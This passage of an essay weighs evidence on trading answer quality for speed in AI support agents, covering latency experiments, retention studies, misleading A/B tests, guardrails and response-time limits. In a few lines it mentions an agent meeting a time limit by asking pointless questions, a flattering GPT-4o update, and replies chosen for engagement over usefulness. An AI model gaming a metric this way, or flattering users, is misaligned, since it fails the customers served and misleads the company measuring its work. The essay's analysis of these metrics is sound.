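More ordinary shortcuts can cost a company time overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers spend 5 minutes on a call and solve 90 percent of problems. Under a new target they spend 4 minutes and solve 70 percent, and every customer with an unsolved problem calls again, with the same chance of success each time. Then

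average work per solved problem = minutes per call ÷ share of problems solved.

This comes to 5.6 minutes before the target and 5.7 after it. Handle time has fallen by 20 percent, but the company does slightly more work, and three customers in ten have to call back instead of one. If the shorter calls still solved 85 percent of problems, the work would fall to 4.7 minutes and the target would probably be worth having.

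Handle time alone can't distinguish these two outcomes. The company also has to link each call to any later call about the same problem. Even then, the formula assumes that dissatisfied customers call back. If some of them give up or cancel instead, the company's workload falls and its figures improve.

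## Evidence on whether users leave

The claim that worse answers drive users away is the last of the three steps in the argument about speed, and it has the weakest evidence. The best-known public case suggests the opposite, because a company gave users slower, better answers and reportedly lost some of those users.

### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent easier questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which could take minutes to answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, this raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among subscribers to Plus, a paid plan.

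In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan. They then got answers from GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest model in the new series, unless they chose a reasoning model. According to The Decoder's summary of a WIRED report, one source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day because reasoning took so long.

If the source is right, many people would rather have a weaker answer now than a better one in a few minutes. But cutting a reply from 600 tokens to 60, as in the running example, saves only about 11 seconds. Someone who would accept a weaker answer to avoid a two-minute wait might still be annoyed to lose the refund instructions to save 11 seconds.

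OpenAI gave different reasons in public. It wrote in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) that it made the change "To maximize choice", and told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Cost is another likely reason, since going from under 1 percent to 7 percent means at least seven times as much use of expensive models by free users.

If daily use fell that autumn, some of the fall may have had nothing to do with waiting, because the router also had a bad start. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that users missed the older models they had lost and resented having no control over which model answered. OpenAI had to fix bugs in the routing, and one computer scientist suspected that the system was combining contradictory answers from different models. OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o for paying users and, as The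 Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes, let people choose the mode by hand.

The router can't have greatly reduced the number of free users unless many of those who newly got slow answers left. If the 7 percent is a share of users, about 6 in every 100 free users were in that group. If one in ten of them stopped visiting on a typical day, daily users would fall by 0.6 percent. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is more than a million people, so OpenAI would have had good reason to care.

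OpenAI's later changes also suggest that users want speed, even from a reasoning model. In January 2026 the company shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on two settings because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and in February it shortened the time on one of them again. But OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't explain whether "prefer" refers to ratings, use or return visits.

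By contrast, Claude Code users complained when Anthropic cut the tool's reasoning. People who rely on an agent for their work may be more willing to wait than people with a casual question. OpenAI's decision to keep the router for Plus and Pro subscribers fits this explanation, although those subscribers also pay more towards its cost.

### Wanting both speed and detail

Users can like both fast replies and full ones. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025), seven students used an AI health coach over several days and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. The coach could search the web, analyse data from the students' phones and send emails.

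Replies that took less than 10 seconds averaged 4.25 stars, and those that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98. Replies rated four or five stars averaged 2,123 characters, while those rated one or two averaged 1,275. So the students tended to prefer quick replies, and perhaps also long ones.

These preferences don't conflict, because response time also depends on how fast the model writes. A company that sees higher ratings for fast replies might decide to shorten its answers, when its customers would be happier with faster hardware.

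Both relationships were weak. The correlation between response time and rating was −0.18, so response time accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings. The correlation for length was 0.07, so length accounted for about half a percent, and with 280 ratings a correlation that small could easily be chance. The gap between 2,123 and 1,275 characters is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it probably compares many high ratings with very few low ones.

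The study also can't show that waiting lowered the ratings. Using a tool takes time, and replies that used one averaged 4.02 stars, compared with 4.38 for the rest. When the tool failed, the average was 3.58. A slow reply may therefore have received a low rating because its web search returned a dead link. Length has a similar problem, since a reply that reports a failure may well be short. To separate these causes, researchers would have to choose at random which replies to delay and which to shorten.

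### Experiments with waiting

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google delayed the results page for randomly chosen users. A 100-millisecond delay reduced daily searches per user by 0.2 percent, a 200-millisecond delay by about 0.3 percent, and a 400-millisecond delay by 0.59 percent.

The effect grew over time. People who had the 400-millisecond delay from the start searched 0.44 percent less than the comparison group in the first three weeks and 0.74 percent less in the next three. They still searched 0.21 percent less over the five weeks after Google removed the delay.

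Bing ran its own experiment with a longer delay. According to *The Cost of Latency*, a blog post about a 2009 industry conference, a two-second delay reduced queries per user by 1.8 percent and revenue per user by 4.3 percent. (Accounts differ on whether the delay was 2 seconds or 1.5.)

This is strong evidence that waiting by itself makes people use a service less. It doesn't show how many leave, because someone who searches 0.6 percent less often is still a user. The results also can't simply be scaled up to longer waits. If Google's drop in searches had grown in proportion to the delay, a two-second delay would have reduced searches by about 3 percent, well above the drop Bing found.

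For chatbots, the best evidence comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On days when a model's provider is busy, its answers take longer for reasons unrelated to the question. The study uses these delays to separate the effect of waiting from the effect of the answer's content.

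In 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1 percent. It had no detectable effect on whether visitors came back on another day that week, though the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 1.1 points to a small gain.

The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday ChatGPT conversations. Slowing a reply from the median of 6 seconds to 18 seconds reduced the chance that the user would send another message by roughly 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 39.2 percent.

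These delays were not assigned at random, and a busy provider might affect a conversation in ways other than delay. On compar:IA, models reasoned slightly less on busy days. Chen and colleagues also point out that a user may stop asking because the answer was good enough. Both sets of data suggest that waiting shortens conversations, but neither shows that it makes people give up on a service.

### Replies that seem too fast

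A faster reply can also make the same answer look worse. For part of the study, compar:IA stored earlier answers to common questions. When someone asked one of these questions again, the site randomly either showed the stored answer all at once or generated a new one, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it.

Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had appeared both gradually and all at once, and had received votes that picked a winner. On average, a text won 57 percent of those votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect.

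A support team that stores answers to common questions would greatly improve its response time, but customers might trust those answers less. The team could display the stored text at a comfortable reading pace, which would give up some of the measured speed gain without making customers wait much longer for the first words.

Visitors who got instant answers were about as likely to ask a second question as those who didn't. So people can think less of an answer without ending the conversation, which is slight evidence against a link between bad answers and lost users. But the first questions were often suggested or assigned to visitors, and fewer than one in ten led to a second.

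Customers may also judge from the speed of a reply whether a bot or a person sent it. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in customer service chats. When human workers using AI replied very quickly, customers who had just seen a chatbot fail took this as a sign that they were still talking to the bot, and their mood worsened. In a 2022 laboratory experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, delaying a chatbot's replies affected novice and experienced users differently. A delay that appeals to newcomers might therefore put off regular customers.

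None of this is a good reason to slow an agent down on purpose. Among compar:IA answers that appeared gradually, those that took longer to write won no more votes, and the extra waiting led users to ask fewer follow-up questions.

### Answer length and retention

No published experiment seems to have changed only the length of an assistant's answers and then tracked how many users stayed. The closest evidence comes from a platform where people role-play with fictional characters. In *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) collected 53 pairs of models from the platform's A/B tests. In each pair, one model kept more of its users than the other on at least six of seven days.

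The researchers compared the two models in each pair on nine characteristics, such as empathy, variety of words and consistency with the character's personality. Message length was most strongly related to retention, the share of users who keep coming back. The models that kept more users tended to write longer messages, and some averaged over 100 words.

Two equally good models would pass the six-day test about one time in eight by luck, if each day were independent. Some of the pairs may therefore not reflect a real difference, but that would weaken the apparent relationship with length rather than create it. The models also differed in how developers had built and trained them, which is a bigger problem because a better model may write longer messages but keep more users for reasons other than length.

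Findings from role-play are also a poor guide to customer support. A role-play character is telling a story, so a longer message gives the user more of it. Accuracy about the character's life made no detectable difference to retention, but a support agent has to get facts such as the refund period right.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) provides better evidence that a chatbot's replies affect retention. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues ran A/B tests on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters, using groups of 10,000 new users a day. In one version, a reward model trained on users' behaviour rejected low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. This made conversations up to 70 percent longer and raised retention by more than 30 percent.

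The assignment was random, so the choice of replies very likely caused the improvement. But the reward model selected for engaging replies, which aren't necessarily more useful, and Chai's users come for entertainment. They can leave as soon as they get bored, while a bank's customers would have to move their accounts.

Longer answers can also be less helpful. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) studied what happened after an AI tutor replied to a confused student. Each extra 100 words was associated with about 20 percent lower odds that the student showed understanding and about 10 percent higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding even after the researchers accounted for length. The tutor may simply have written more when a student was more confused, so the result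 doesn't show that cutting words would help.

A company with many customers could easily run the missing experiment. It could randomly assign each customer to get either short or full answers for six months, and delay the answers for a random half of the short-answer group so that they took as long as full ones. If the delayed group still cancelled more often than the full-answer group, the short answers themselves would be the cause. Comparing the delayed and undelayed groups would show how much speed affected cancellations.

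Even that experiment would treat retention as the goal, but retention is also a proxy metric. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) warns that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest". Customers may stay because leaving is a nuisance, or leave despite good support because they no longer need the product.

### How worse results raised Bing's numbers

A quick A/B test can mislead a company about whether short answers hurt. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug made Bing show some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent.

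People searched more because they hadn't found what they wanted. They also clicked on more adverts, which looked relevant next to such bad results. Bing's executives were trying to increase its share of all searches and its revenue, and by these measures the bug was a large improvement.

Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting a month's queries into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

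A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an invented example, 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that makes them search again raises queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 22,000. A test that ended in the first week would show only this rise. If users gradually get fed up and cut back to 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17,600.

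The first part, the number of users, can't reveal the damage in an A/B test because the company sets the size of each group. Queries per session is ambiguous because a low number can mean that people found their answer or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main measure, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

The curt support agent could produce the same misleading result. Customers who don't get the refund instructions ask again, so messages per customer go up. A company that counts messages as engagement would see both engagement and response time improve. The follow-up questions in the compar:IA and WildChat data may also come from incomplete answers rather than greater interest, although the researchers tried to compare answers that differed only in response time.

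Early trends can mislead as well. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which the new version started out worse but seemed to improve over four days, and a simple projection suggested it would soon overtake the old one. Such trends often mean nothing, because an average of a few days' data fluctuates a lot before it settles. The growing effect in Google's experiment is more convincing because the experiment followed the same people for six weeks.

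### Guardrail metrics

Kohavi and colleagues recommend using guardrails when trying to raise Bing's revenue, so that measures such as sessions per user don't fall. They base this advice on incidents like the bug, not on a comparison of teams that use guardrails with teams that don't.

The right guardrail depends on the service. Frequent return visits are a good sign for a search engine, but a support customer who returns may still have the same problem, so a drop in sessions per user could be good news for a support agent. Repeat contacts about the same problem would be a better guardrail, along with human grades for a sample of replies. A guardrail based on popularity can also fail, since more people came back daily in the A/B tests of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

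Guardrails need enough data to detect the harm they are supposed to prevent. A company would need about 31,000 customers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in monthly churn from 5 to 5.5 percent in a one-month test. With 5,000 in each, it would miss the rise four times out of five.

A team that reads "no significant change in churn" as "no harm" will therefore approve many harmful versions. It is safer to decide in advance how big a rise in churn would be unacceptable, and to approve the faster version only if the data rule out a rise that large. A small company may never have enough customers to meet this much stricter standard, and would then have to rely on measures that change sooner, such as repeat contacts.

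### Long-run holdout groups

A holdout group is a small, randomly chosen set of users who keep the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. The company can then look for effects that were too slow to show up in the original test. Google's delay experiments similarly followed the same users for six weeks, and Google would have underestimated the loss if it had stopped after three.

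Pop-up ads at Amazon are another example. According to one insider, they won their A/B tests and stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were reducing long-term revenue.

Holdouts are especially useful for detecting many small losses. Suppose a team makes its agent a little faster every two weeks, and each change adds 0.1 percentage points to a monthly churn of 5 percent. The team would need about 750,000 customers in each group to detect one such change in a one-month test. After a year of 26 changes, churn would be 7.6 percent, assuming the effects add up. If the team had kept a holdout group on the original version, it could detect the total increase with about 1,400 customers in each group.

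Running a test for longer doesn't always make the result more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for several of Bing's key metrics stopped shrinking as the weeks went by. A company may therefore need a larger holdout group as well as a longer test. It also has to recognise the same people over time, which is harder when it relies on browser cookies than when customers log in.

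If the new version is better, the people in the group spend months with a worse one. For an agent that handles urgent problems, a company might reasonably decide that this would do them too much harm.

### A limit instead of a score

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding speed once it is good enough. A company could subtract this penalty from an agent's score for useful answers:

penalty = weight × (response time − limit), or zero if the reply is within the limit

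With a 10-second limit, an 8-second reply incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to shorten it. Unlike the English ambulance target, the penalty still gives the agent a reason to cut a 40-second reply to 20 seconds.

The compar:IA data give some support for a limit. Chen and colleagues sorted conversations into ten equal groups by how slow the answers were for their length and model, then compared how often visitors asked a second question:

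| Conversations | Median wait | Second questions, compared with the fastest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest eight tenths | 10 to 40 s | Less than 0.5 points' difference |
| Ninth tenth | 55 s | 0.9 points lower |
| Slowest tenth | 111 s | 3.6 points lower |

On this site, an agent that already answered within about 40 seconds would have gained very little from being faster. But in the WildChat data, most of the loss came between the fastest and second-fastest tenths of replies. Compared with the fastest tenth, users were 1.4 points less likely to continue after the second-fastest and 2.2 points less likely after the slowest. WildChat replies were much quicker overall, and visitors to a comparison site may expect to wait, so probably no single time limit suits every service.

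A company could find its own limit on response time by delaying some replies by a few seconds without changing the text, as Google did to measure its losses. If a five-second delay has no visible effect on repeat contacts or cancellations, the agent can use that time to give a fuller answer. The limit should cover the total wait for an answer that solves the problem, because an agent can meet any limit on single replies by asking pointless questions.

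Letting users choose between fast and thorough answers helps those who know what they want, but products still need a sensible default. Before the router, under 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users used reasoning models, and The Decoder notes that most users don't know that models differ in ability. Most Claude Code users also stayed on the default effort setting.
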